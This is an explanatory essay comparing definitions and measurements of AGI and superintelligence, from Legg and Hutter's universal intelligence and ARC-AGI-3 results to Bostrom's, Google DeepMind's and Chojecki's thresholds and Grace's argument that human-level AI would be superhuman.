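Another problem is that a model may have seen the test questions, or very similar ones, in its training data, since psychological tests are often short and many are available online. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that passes a test of understanding other minds by matching it to examples it has seen, and might then fail in an unfamiliar situation. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest rewording the questions to catch this.

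Prunty and colleagues start from existing AI benchmarks instead. A language model rates how heavily each question draws on each of 18 capabilities, using a scale written by experts, and the researchers then estimate the level of demand at which an AI system begins to fail. In the six systems they profiled, scores varied more between capabilities than between model families. This method doesn't produce an AGI score, but it accounts better for the difficulty of questions, which matters because we learn different things about a system from its failures on easy and hard questions.

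### What full marks would mean

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude physical abilities and the pooled expertise of many people from their definition, so an AI could score 100% without being able to repair a pipe or match a specialist surgeon's knowledge. Their sample questions are in English, and they do not mean the score to predict which jobs AI will automate.

In another respect, the standard is higher than it sounds. Full marks represent a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the tested abilities, which takes more than a college degree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates the definition highly for saying exactly whom AI must match. But many educated adults would lose points somewhere, perhaps in calculus or musical judgement, so a system with 100% would outscore many of the people it is supposed to resemble on the test as a whole.

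The score is also capped in each domain, so it does not measure ability beyond the cap. An AI that does mathematics as well as a proficient adult gets the full ten points, and so does one that proves theorems no mathematician could. Two systems could both score 100% even if one was at about human level in every domain and the other was far beyond it in nine. Hendrycks and colleagues treat superintelligence as a separate category, and their score cannot measure how close a system is to it.

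Burnell and colleagues also propose a ten-part profile, but theirs includes attention, social cognition and metacognition as separate domains. People and AI systems would do the same tasks under the same conditions, and each part would show the percentage of people the system outperforms. The profile could therefore place a system at the 55th percentile for attention and the 99th for reasoning, where Hendrycks and colleagues might award full marks for both.

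Even a system just above the median in all ten abilities would be unusual by human standards. If the abilities were unrelated in people, only about one person in 1,000 would be above the median in all ten. Because human abilities are correlated, the true share is larger, but still less than half. When Burnell and colleagues published the proposal in March 2026, they had not yet scored any real system, and they illustrated the proposal with three invented profiles.

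## AGI as the ability to learn what one was not built for

An ability profile shows what a system can do when it is tested. Other definitions of AGI depend on how well a system learns things that its developers did not prepare it for. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) sorts definitions partly by whether they concern what AI can do straight away or what it can learn to do.

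A system can be very skilled and still unable to learn. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. If the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply to any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program. They looked for what psychologists' definitions had in common and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

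An *environment* here is anything that responds to each of the agent's actions with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good player notices after a while and changes the guess. Nobody tells the agent how the environment works, so it has to find out, and any reward it misses while learning lowers its score.

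An agent's universal intelligence is the reward it can expect in every possible environment, added up so that simple environments count for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Υ(π) | The universal intelligence of agent π |
| π | The agent: a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far |
| μ | One environment, including its goal, which is implicit in the rewards |
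| E | All environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that π can expect to collect in μ, from 0 to 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of μ: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it |

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. The formula halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. Legg and Hutter base this on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people who see the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10 to come next. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but people grading an IQ test would mark that answer wrong.

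A narrow system scores so low because of the weights. Suppose chess had a complexity of 20 bits, which is a large underestimate. A perfect chess program would get about one millionth of a point for it. A crude learner that collected 1% of the reward in a 5-bit environment would get over 300 times as much.

Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can work out K for every environment. To prove that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out all the shorter ones, and there is no general way to tell whether a running program will ever stop. Legg and Hutter accept this because they were offering a definition, not a test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, tried to get closer to a test but warned that building a practical one "is not straightforward". AGI Society mentions another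 attempt, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test by Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, which puts agents in automatically generated environments and allows for agents that work at very different speeds.

The measure also has no natural point at which an agent becomes an AGI. A program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher than one that acts at random, and higher than Deep Blue. It scores higher if it also remembers the previous step, and higher again if it plans one step ahead. AIXI scores highest. It is an ideal agent that considers every possible environment and future before each action, and no real computer could run it. *From AGI to ASI* uses the measure to characterise superintelligence, but using it for human-level AI would require knowing the human score, which Legg and Hutter do not. They suggest that it may not be much higher than that of some learning programs,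 because so much of the brain specialises in processing input from the human senses.

The choice of weights is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The length of a program also depends on the programming language, so the weights do too. Legg and Hutter reply that changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, and that this number is small for reasonable languages. But even ten bits would change an environment's weight by a factor of about 1,000, which could reverse the order of two agents.

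### Learning as efficiently as a person

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed a definition that is easier to turn into a test. As Goldfeder and colleagues quote it, a system's intelligence is its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The definition accounts for what the system already knew, how much practice it had, and how far the new tasks differ from what it practised. For example, two people might reach the same standard at a card game, one after five rounds and the other after 500. They are equally skilled, but by Chollet's definition the faster learner is more intelligent, unless that person already knew a similar game.

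ARC Prize, the foundation behind Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks, uses this idea in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Unlike universal intelligence, this definition sets a threshold for AGI, at the human level.

In the first two benchmarks, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The tasks are meant to be easy for people. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and each task in ARC-AGI-2 was solved by at least two members of the public. AI can now solve nearly all the tasks in both. In November 2026, ARC Prize listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on the first and 95.8% on the second.

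ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions. Players have to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each level combines the game's mechanics in a harder way than the one before. *Schema* (2026) lists 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official evaluations and 55 private ones for a competition. ARC Prize hides most of the games so that nobody can train a model to memorise them.

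The benchmark measures efficiency by counting actions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced it, acknowledges that computing power, time and data are also resources, but uses actions because they allow a standard comparison between people and machines. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Later levels count for more. The penalty for extra actions is quadratic, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns about a quarter of the credit for that level.

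### What GPT-6 Astra's scores measure

In July 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserves its reasoning between requests. With preserved reasoning and the maximum effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average. ARC Prize concluded that Astra had surpassed human parity in action efficiency.

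This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected AI to remain less efficient than people even after it learned to finish the games. Instead, the best models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. Astra kept notes in an algebraic shorthand of its own, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves to make next.

OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, announced that the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. ARC Prize's co-founder Mike Knoop says in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that "we lack evidence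 to call this AGI yet". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was also impressed, but in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) he says the key question is how robust the ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

The benchmark's short time scale is another reason for caution. ARC Prize's testers tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, or one every ten minutes, so the benchmark measures how well a system learns things that people learn in minutes. "Any skill a human can" also includes trades that take people years to master, and a system that learns a small game quickly may not be able to build up experience over months.

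Efficiency can also be measured in money rather than actions. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra's run at maximum effort cost $17,332, or about $315 per game if it played each of the 55 semi-private games once. By that measure people were still much more efficient. The action count also starts at the first move, so it leaves out Astra's training. Chollet's definition is supposed to adjust for earlier experience, but people also bring a lifetime of experience to the games, and there is no agreed way to compare that with Astra's training.

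Other companies' models had caught up by November, when ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Weaker models scored much lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 but less than 3% on ARC-AGI-3, so skill at finding the rule in a few examples does not guarantee skill at exploring an unfamiliar game.

### Whether to test the model or the whole system

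The two harnesses gave Astra very different scores at the same effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Effort setting | Standard harness | Harness that preserves reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve the game, but between requests the model keeps only the notes it writes. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It also carries forward the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations to fit the context window.

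OpenAI had already argued for these features in July. In its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 solved all six levels of a game. No leading model had got past the first level of that game with the official harness. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 also needed the adapter to reach 100%.

The Next Web treats the standard score as the one the benchmark supports. ARC Prize now publishes both the standard score and the adapter score because they measure different things. The standard harness allows a fair comparison between models, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter score shows how well a model does with the memory its developer built for it.

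The adapter seems fairer for a comparison with people. A person playing a game remembers their reasoning from one move to the next, and would also do worse if they forgot everything except their notes. The adapter's features manage memory in general and were not designed for these games. With it, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, which suggests Astra's main difficulty in the standard harness was remembering what it had worked out. ARC Prize's definition of AGI also refers to a "system", and the memory is part of the system that customers use.

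But not everything around a model should count as part of its ability. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize does not treat the two sets of results as directly comparable. If engineers had written the maze programs, part of the skill would have been theirs, and in Chollet's terms it would have been something the system already knew.

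A claim about one system should also rest on that system's own results. AGI Society points out that a stronger internal model produced the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI announced in September, and that Astra only helped to formalise and verify it. Although the proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, it doesn't show that Astra can make such discoveries.

### The case for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

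Goldfeder and colleagues, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, agree with Chollet that learning matters more than a list of skills. But in February 2026 they argued that the field should stop using human ability as its standard and drop the term AGI. Their main reason is that people are specialists. Evolution made us good at what our ancestors needed to survive, such as walking, seeing and planning, and we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots.

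Goldfeder and colleagues use Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, as their main example. Carlsen shows how far a person can adapt to chess, yet ordinary computers play much better, and programming them to do so is not especially hard. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and that Carlsen is good only by human standards. If they are right, an AI that matches people at everything they do has matched a particular collection of talents, and it is a mistake to call it "general".

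They also doubt that complete generality is possible, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method does better on average than any other if every possible problem counts equally. A method does well on some problems because it makes assumptions that fit them, and those assumptions are wrong for other problems. They add that a system with limited resources will usually do better if it concentrates on fewer tasks, so they would use separate AIs for folding proteins and folding laundry.

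Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence is a proposed replacement for AGI. It describes an AI that could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, as well as to useful tasks beyond human ability. The measure of progress is how fast the AI learns a new task.

The argument that humans are specialised is convincing, but the theorem only rules out a system that is best at everything, not one that learns well across a very wide range of real tasks. The problems we meet in the world are not a random sample of all possible problems, because the world has regularities that a learner can use. Legg and Hutter's formula gives simple environments more weight for a similar reason, and some agents do score higher than others on it.

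Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence has some of the same problems as the definitions it would replace. Goldfeder and colleagues don't say which tasks are useful or how fast an AI must learn. They require a model to be able to surpass people at *any* human task, though it need not master all of them at once. That is much harder than matching a typical adult, and closer to what most people mean by superintelligence. Someone who adopted this goal instead of AGI would have no name for a system that learns about as well as a person.

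### General over which tasks?

*The Relativity of AGI* expresses the point about specialisation mathematically. It judges an agent by its performance on a *task distribution*, which specifies how likely each task is to come up. An agent that does well at one task and badly at another can pass as general if only the first task ever comes up, but fails if only the second does. Calling the agent an AGI therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the distribution.

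Requiring a system to do well under every distribution of tasks amounts to judging it by its lowest score, because the least favourable distribution contains only the system's worst task. Legg judges systems this way in his definition of AGI.

*The Relativity of AGI* also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system lose its status as an AGI, which is too strong. The proof works only if the change is larger than the failure rate that the definition allows. If the definition allows a system to fail 5% of the time, a system that almost never fails would keep its status until about 5% of the probability had moved to tasks it cannot do. A system that already failed 4% of the time would lose its status after a shift of just over 1%. Small shifts therefore matter much more for systems near the threshold than for those well above it.

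The usual reply is that people are the only example of general ability we have. Goldfeder et al. attribute this view to Hendrycks et al. and Morris et al. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has also accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that the brain is general because, given enough time, memory and data, it could learn anything a computer can compute. Goldfeder et al. answer that real people have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

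They are right about real people, but a human standard can still be useful. If every claim of generality needs a task distribution, the tasks that people do or can learn are a sensible choice. We know that a mind can handle a broad range of them, we can measure how quickly people learn them, and they include most of the work that AI might take over. "General" then means general over human tasks, and a system could meet that standard and still be unable to do countless things that no person has ever needed to do.

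## What counts as superintelligence

A system that matched people at everything they can do would be general, but few people would call it superintelligent. Definitions of superintelligence require a system to outperform people across a similarly wide range of tasks. They differ on which people it must outperform, and by how much.

### The definitions of Good and Bostrom

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". "Any man" includes the best person at each activity, so the machine would have to beat the best mathematician at mathematics and the best novelist at writing novels, not just outdo one gifted all-rounder.

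Good then reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good treats self-improvement as a consequence of ultraintelligence, whereas El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, make it part of the definition. They place ultraintelligence above superintelligence and require the machine to be able to improve its own architecture. A machine that far surpassed everyone but could not do this would be ultraintelligent by Good's definition but not by theirs.

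In 1998, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. He counted social skills and general wisdom among these fields, along with creativity in science. A machine that was brilliant at physics but had poor social skills would not qualify. The intellect could be made of any material, from networked computers to cultured brain tissue, and would not have to be conscious. Bostrom excludes companies and the scientific community, although they can do things that no individual can, because he argues that they are not intellects and that in many fields they do much worse than one human brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

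Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines the term in two ways. One definition requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance in virtually all domains, without saying which humans. The other, which Wilks (2019) quotes, requires it to "greatly outperform the best current human minds" across many very general domains. This definition compares the intellect with the most capable humans, but "many" domains could be far fewer than virtually all. Wilks notes that Bostrom concedes this definition is vague.

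### Breadth, level and margin

These definitions combine three requirements. A superintelligence must work across virtually all domains, perform above the best humans, and do so by a wide margin. The everyday phrase "smarter than humans" blurs them together, but a system can meet any two and fail the other:

- A chess engine beats the world champion by a wide margin, but only at chess.
- A system could greatly outperform the typical adult in every field and still lose to the specialists in each one.
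- A system that narrowly beat the best specialist in every field, which is enough for the top of Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, would lack only the margin.

The margin is the hardest of the three to define. Suppose the best radiologists read 98% of scans correctly. A perfect system would score only two percentage points higher, yet it would eliminate every error they make. Other fields might measure performance by the time it takes to finish a proof or the number of games won out of a hundred, so "much smarter" has no common scale.

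There are also tasks at which no system, however intelligent, can outperform a careful person. Noughts and crosses, for example, always ends in a draw when both players are careful. A definition that required a wide lead at every task would therefore rule out every possible system.

### Google DeepMind's bar: a whole research field, ten years, 2010 technology

*From AGI to ASI* gives the most concrete account of the margin. It treats intelligence as a continuum, with AGI at the level of the median human, the ideal agent AIXI at the far end, and ASI somewhere between them. On this view, the exact thresholds matter less than having a large gap between AGI and ASI.

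The Google DeepMind researchers require an ASI to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. They compare it with groups because one AI can run as millions of copies at once, which makes it hard to say whether it is an individual or a group, and so whether to compare it with one expert or many. To cover both cases, they require the system to beat the best result that people could achieve, whether alone or in a group of the ideal size. For example, if individuals write better poems than groups do, the system has to outperform the best poet.

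They ask the reader to imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, about as many as in an entire specialised research field or a large corporation, spending ten years on a single problem. The experts have only the technology and cultural resources, such as textbooks, that were available in 2010. An ASI must reliably do better than this group and be faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more". A group of 20,000 experts would put in 200,000 person-years of work, and the ASI would have to produce something better within about one year.

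The 2010 date keeps the human standard from rising as people's tools improve. Without it, people could in the extreme case match any ASI at any task by building their own ASI and asking it for the answer, so no system could ever qualify. According to *From AGI to ASI*, experts starting from the technology of 2010 could not do this because ten years would not be long enough. The history of the 2010s gives this some support. Many thousands of AI researchers worked through that decade with steadily improving computers and did not build a superintelligence, though nobody had coordinated them for that purpose.

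A drawback of fixing the date is that a system could pass the test and still be outperformed by organisations of its own time, since a company in 2030 will have AI tools that no one had in 2010. ASI in this sense far exceeds what people could do largely without modern AI, but may not far exceed what they can do with it.

The requirement of a tenfold speedup also needs qualifying. It seems reasonable for work that is mostly thinking, such as proving theorems or designing software. In other work, a system might find a cleverer experiment, but it would still have to wait for the result. If a problem can only be solved by watching patients for five years, no amount of intelligence will produce the observations in six months.

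Nobody could run this test directly, because the experts are hypothetical. A judge would have to estimate what the experts would have achieved, perhaps from large past projects. This makes the test useful for describing a goal but poor for deciding close cases.

The researchers considered another definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system would be an ASI if it performed virtually the same alone as with the help of a large group of people. They rejected it partly because it sets a higher bar, possibly much higher, since people with good AI tools might still contribute to systems far beyond them, and partly because the name is misleading. Even if people could add nothing to the system's thinking, they would be far from obsolete, because someone would still have to use it to produce things that people find worthwhile.

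### A ladder of relative ability

By 2006 the best chess programs always beat people, but for about another decade a person working with a program could still do better than a program alone. Beating people and no longer benefiting from their help are therefore separate thresholds, and a scale used in discussions of AI alignment has a name for each.

| Rung | Meaning within one domain | Example |
|---|---|---|
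| Par-human | Sometimes wins and sometimes loses against people | A home computer against a strong amateur at chess, 1991 |
| High-human | Performs as well as exceptionally able people | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its performance | Chess around 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Far above human level, or wins in ways that shock experts | First signs in the board game Go, 2017 |
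| Optimal | No better performance is possible | Draughts, 2007 |

Systems do not have to reach the rungs in this order. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so optimal play in that game is not superhuman. A more important exception is a system with strange weak spots, which might play far better than any master but occasionally make a move that a master can see is wrong. Such a system would be strongly superhuman without being efficient, and a person checking its moves would still be useful.

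Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* uses a shorter version of the ladder and defines a superintelligence as strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. "Optimal" is included to cover tasks like noughts and crosses, where no one can do better than a draw. "Strongly superhuman" means better than all humans by a significant margin. The level below, "weakly superhuman", means better than everyone most of the time and better than most people all of the time.

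Yudkowsky adds that a superintelligence should almost always be efficient relative to every person and group of people, meaning that nobody could predict the direction of its errors or think of a plan that served its goals better than its own. It might not know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun, for example, but if a person could tell that its estimate was probably 10% too low, it would already have corrected for that. This is close to the "human obsolescence" definition that the Google DeepMind researchers rejected. Yudkowsky's superintelligence therefore has fewer exploitable weaknesses than theirs, which could outperform an entire research field and still benefit from a colleague's advice.

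### Counting wins over teams of experts

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to turn superintelligence into something that testers could measure. Testers sort tasks into families, such as software repair or web research. In each family, the AI and a team of human experts, or the best existing automated system, do the same tasks under the same limits on cost and equipment. The AI's lead in the family is then:

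m = (A − H) / (s / √n)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m | The standardised lead in one family of tasks |
| A | The AI's average quality score, from 0 to 1 |
| H | The experts' average quality score |
| s | How much the gap between them varies from task to task (its standard deviation) |
| n | The number of tasks in the family |

The AI wins the family if *m* reaches a threshold that the testers publish beforehand, for example 2. The AI must win at least 95% of families. The formal condition is stricter and requires it to win every family. Chojecki acknowledges this and keeps the 95% as a reminder. A system with one serious weakness could pass the 95% rule but fail the stricter one.

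A lead of 2 on this scale shows only that the lead is probably not due to chance. The more tasks testers use, the smaller the gap in average scores the AI needs to reach it. Suppose the gap between the AI and the experts has a standard deviation of 0.10. With 25 tasks, the AI needs to lead by 0.04, for example by averaging 0.84 against the experts' 0.80. With 2,500 tasks, it needs to lead by only 0.004. The formula therefore tests whether a system is above the experts, but not whether it is far above them. Dropping √n from the formula, or requiring a fixed gap, would bring it closer to Good's and Bostrom's meaning.

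Chojecki sets further conditions. The system must cost little for the work it does, discover and install new tools, and coordinate well with other agents. In at least 80% of the families, its self-improvement must not be slowing down, and in the others it must not slow by much. A system far better than every expert team would therefore not qualify if its self-improvement had started to slow in every family. Like El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, Chojecki makes self-improvement part of the definition, whereas Good derived it.

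### Four test cases

The differences between these definitions are easiest to see in cases that are "super" in only one way, such as a chess engine, an average human mind running a thousand times faster, a million copies of an average worker, or a single system equal to the best expert in every field.

| Definition | Chess engine | Mind at 1,000 times the speed | A million average workers | Equal to the best expert in every field |
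|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | No | Only if time can replace talent | No | No |
| Bostrom, 1998 | No | Only in a "weak" sense | No | No |
| Bostrom, 2014 | No | Yes, as a speed superintelligence | Only if very well organised | Depends on the wording |
| *From AGI to ASI* | No | No | No | Between AGI and ASI |
| Yudkowsky | No | Very unlikely | No | No |
| Chojecki | No | Unlikely | No | No |

The *chess engine* meets none of the definitions because it lacks breadth. It is superhuman and efficient on the ladder, and it would win one family of tasks in Chojecki's test if the testers included chess.

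The *fast mind* is harder to judge. Bostrom (1998), in the mailing-list post *FAQ*, called it "weak superintelligence". A strong superintelligence would also be better in kind, as a human brain is better than a dog's. Speeding up a dog's brain would never make it equivalent to a human one, and a sped-up human might likewise never match some minds. Bostrom warned that the line between weak and strong might not be clear-cut. "Weak superintelligence" has since acquired a different meaning: a general system, fast or not, that exceeds nearly all individuals on most tasks but not by a wide margin on all of them.

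By 2014 Bostrom had replaced the two terms with three: speed, collective and quality superintelligence. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster (Pablo, *Speed superintelligence*). A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent" (Pablo and Leo, *Quality superintelligence*). A typical human mind that has been sped up enough fits the speed category by definition. It is less clear that it meets Bostrom's general requirement to greatly outperform the best human minds, because only its speed has changed.

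At a thousand times normal speed, however, the mind could gain a breadth of knowledge that no human lifetime allows. Ten years of study would take it less than four days, so in one calendar year it could spend ten years on each of a hundred fields, if it remembered what it learned and did not lose interest. Whether it could also surpass the best specialists depends on how much great work comes from long practice and how much from rare talent, and nobody knows that for every field.

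*Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of that part of Bostrom's book, notes that the outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. A five-second remark from a colleague would take well over an hour to arrive, and a week-long laboratory experiment would feel like 19 years. *From AGI to ASI* holds that the mind would fall short even at pure thinking. It would do 1,000 years of thinking in the year it was allowed, while 20,000 experts would do 200,000 years of work. It could win only on problems where one long train of thought is worth far more than many short ones.

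In one year, the *million average workers* would put in a million years of work, five times the experts' total. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* explains that groups can do more cognitive work than individuals simply by adding their members' work together, as a large accounting firm does. A million workers could check every invoice in a country. But adding people helps only when a job divides into parts. *Superintelligence 5* suggests that a person working at ten times normal speed would find a single fact on the internet ten times faster, while ten people searching at once would save only a little time.

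If all the workers were copies of the same person, they would also lack one of the main advantages of real teams, which combine different knowledge and ways of thinking. A million copies would begin with the same gaps and tend to make the same mistakes. If one could not follow a proof in algebraic geometry, none could. They could train for different specialities, but this would take years at ordinary speed, and they would still have average talent. The group therefore fails the tests that require it to beat the best individuals in virtually every field.

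Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes a workforce of copies for a different reason, since a workforce is not an intellect. His 2014 category of collective superintelligence could include one, but only if the group as a whole vastly outperformed any existing system across many general domains. The largest companies already employ more than a million people, so numbers alone cannot be enough. The copies would have to work together far better than any present organisation.

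According to *Superintelligence 5*, each of the three forms could eventually create the others, so their "indirect reach" is the same. For example, a million workers might produce a quality superintelligence after a century of AI research. But being able to build a superintelligence doesn't make something a superintelligence. Otherwise humanity might already count as one, and *From AGI to ASI* fixes its date at 2010 to rule out this argument.

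The *best expert in every field* meets the requirement of breadth but has no margin. Good's definition excludes it because it surpasses nobody at their own speciality. In Chojecki's test it would win no families, because a tie gives a lead of zero, while the chess engine might win one. The test counts only wins, so it cannot distinguish a system that ties with every expert from one that loses to them all.

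That is an odd verdict on a system with abilities that no human has ever had. Comparing it with specialists one field at a time also leaves out what it could do by combining its knowledge across fields. A question about a new epidemic might need a virologist, a statistician, an economist and a lawyer, who would spend much of their time explaining things to one another. The system would have all four kinds of expertise. This supports the remark in *From AGI to ASI* that such a system would arguably already be a form of superintelligence.

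The system might also pass the paper's much higher bar, because the paper allows an ASI to consist of many copies. Engineers with enough computers could run 20,000 copies at ten times human speed, creating a group as large as the imagined research field, with every member at the top of every discipline. This group would probably beat the human experts on problems that divide into parts. On problems that depend on one person's insight, it might only match them, and running faster would not change that. Good's definition depends on how well a machine performs, so the number of copies would not matter.

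## Why the first human-level AI would already be superhuman

Grace has argued that AI may skip the stage of being about as able as a person and go straight to superintelligence, because a system at least as good as people at everything will be far better than them at most things. The argument goes back to *Superintelligence Reading Group* (2014), a set of notes for people reading Bostrom's book together online. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) repeats it under the heading "'Human-level' is superhuman", and *From AGI to ASI* also predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman on many tasks.

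### The argument from uneven skills

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Different skills reach human level at different times.
2. An AI is human-level only once it is at least as good as a human at every skill.
3. Skills that are already above human level do not fall back while the last ones catch up.
4. Therefore, when the last skill reaches human level, the others are above it.

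Grace doesn't state the third premise, but it is easy to accept. If a new model were worse at arithmetic than the old one, its developers could give it a calculator.

Arithmetic is also Grace's evidence for the first premise. A human-level AI built in 2015 would have been much better at it than people, because computers had passed people at arithmetic decades earlier. Later evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems and measures their *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that the horizon for contest mathematics was doubling about every three months. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, which METR had to measure differently, was doubling about every 20 months. If both rates held for 20 months,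 the mathematics horizon would grow about a hundredfold while the driving horizon doubled. Horizons for operating a computer by sight were growing about as fast as those for programming, but were 40 to 100 times shorter.

Models have improved a great deal since then, so the levels are out of date, but the unevenness probably remains. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

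The second premise is the one to dispute, because judging a system by its lowest score is only one way to combine its scores across tasks. Under a definition that requires only most tasks, the first system to qualify could be better than people at just over half of the tasks and worse at the rest, so it would not be superhuman across the board. Grace considered a similarly loose meaning, "competitive with a human", for a machine that has some superhuman talents and lacks some human skills. But companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so by that standard a microscope might be superhuman. Even so, Grace also warned that predictions about human-level AI may come true before any AI meets the strict definition.

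### Five skills

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI has five skills and a score of 1 means as good as a typical person. Every score doubles each year.

| Skill | Now | After one year | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 8 | 16 | 32 | 128 |
| Recall | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 |
| Writing | 2 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Planning | 1 | 2 | 4 | 16 |
| Negotiation | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |

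The AI becomes human-level after two years, when its negotiation skill reaches 1. By then its other skills are between 4 and 32 times human level. All five skills improve at the same rate in this example, so the other four are ahead only because they started higher. If negotiation also improved more slowly than the rest, the gaps would be larger.

The scale is only illustrative, because nobody knows what it would mean to be 32 times as good as a person at recall, let alone at writing. The conclusion doesn't depend on the scale, since it follows from the order in which the skills pass human level, but the word "far" in "far superhuman" does. Noughts and crosses is also not the only task with little room above the human level. AI Impacts' *Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022) adds choosing lunch from a menu and writing down a phone number, which a machine could do better mainly by being faster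 or cheaper.

### Matching everyone at once

Another argument, which assumes nothing about progress, is that some definitions require an AI to do anything that any human can do, and no single human can do that. AI Impacts points out that a single human brain therefore doesn't prove that human-level intelligence is possible, because no brain performs every task as well as the brain that is best at it. The human population as a whole does prove it, but a population is expensive. If each brain had room for the knowledge of only one career, a machine that could do every career would have to store far more than a brain, and might cost far more to run. AI Impacts therefore counts only the labour of the person who does a given task. By that measure, humanity can already do any task as well as its best member for the cost of one worker.

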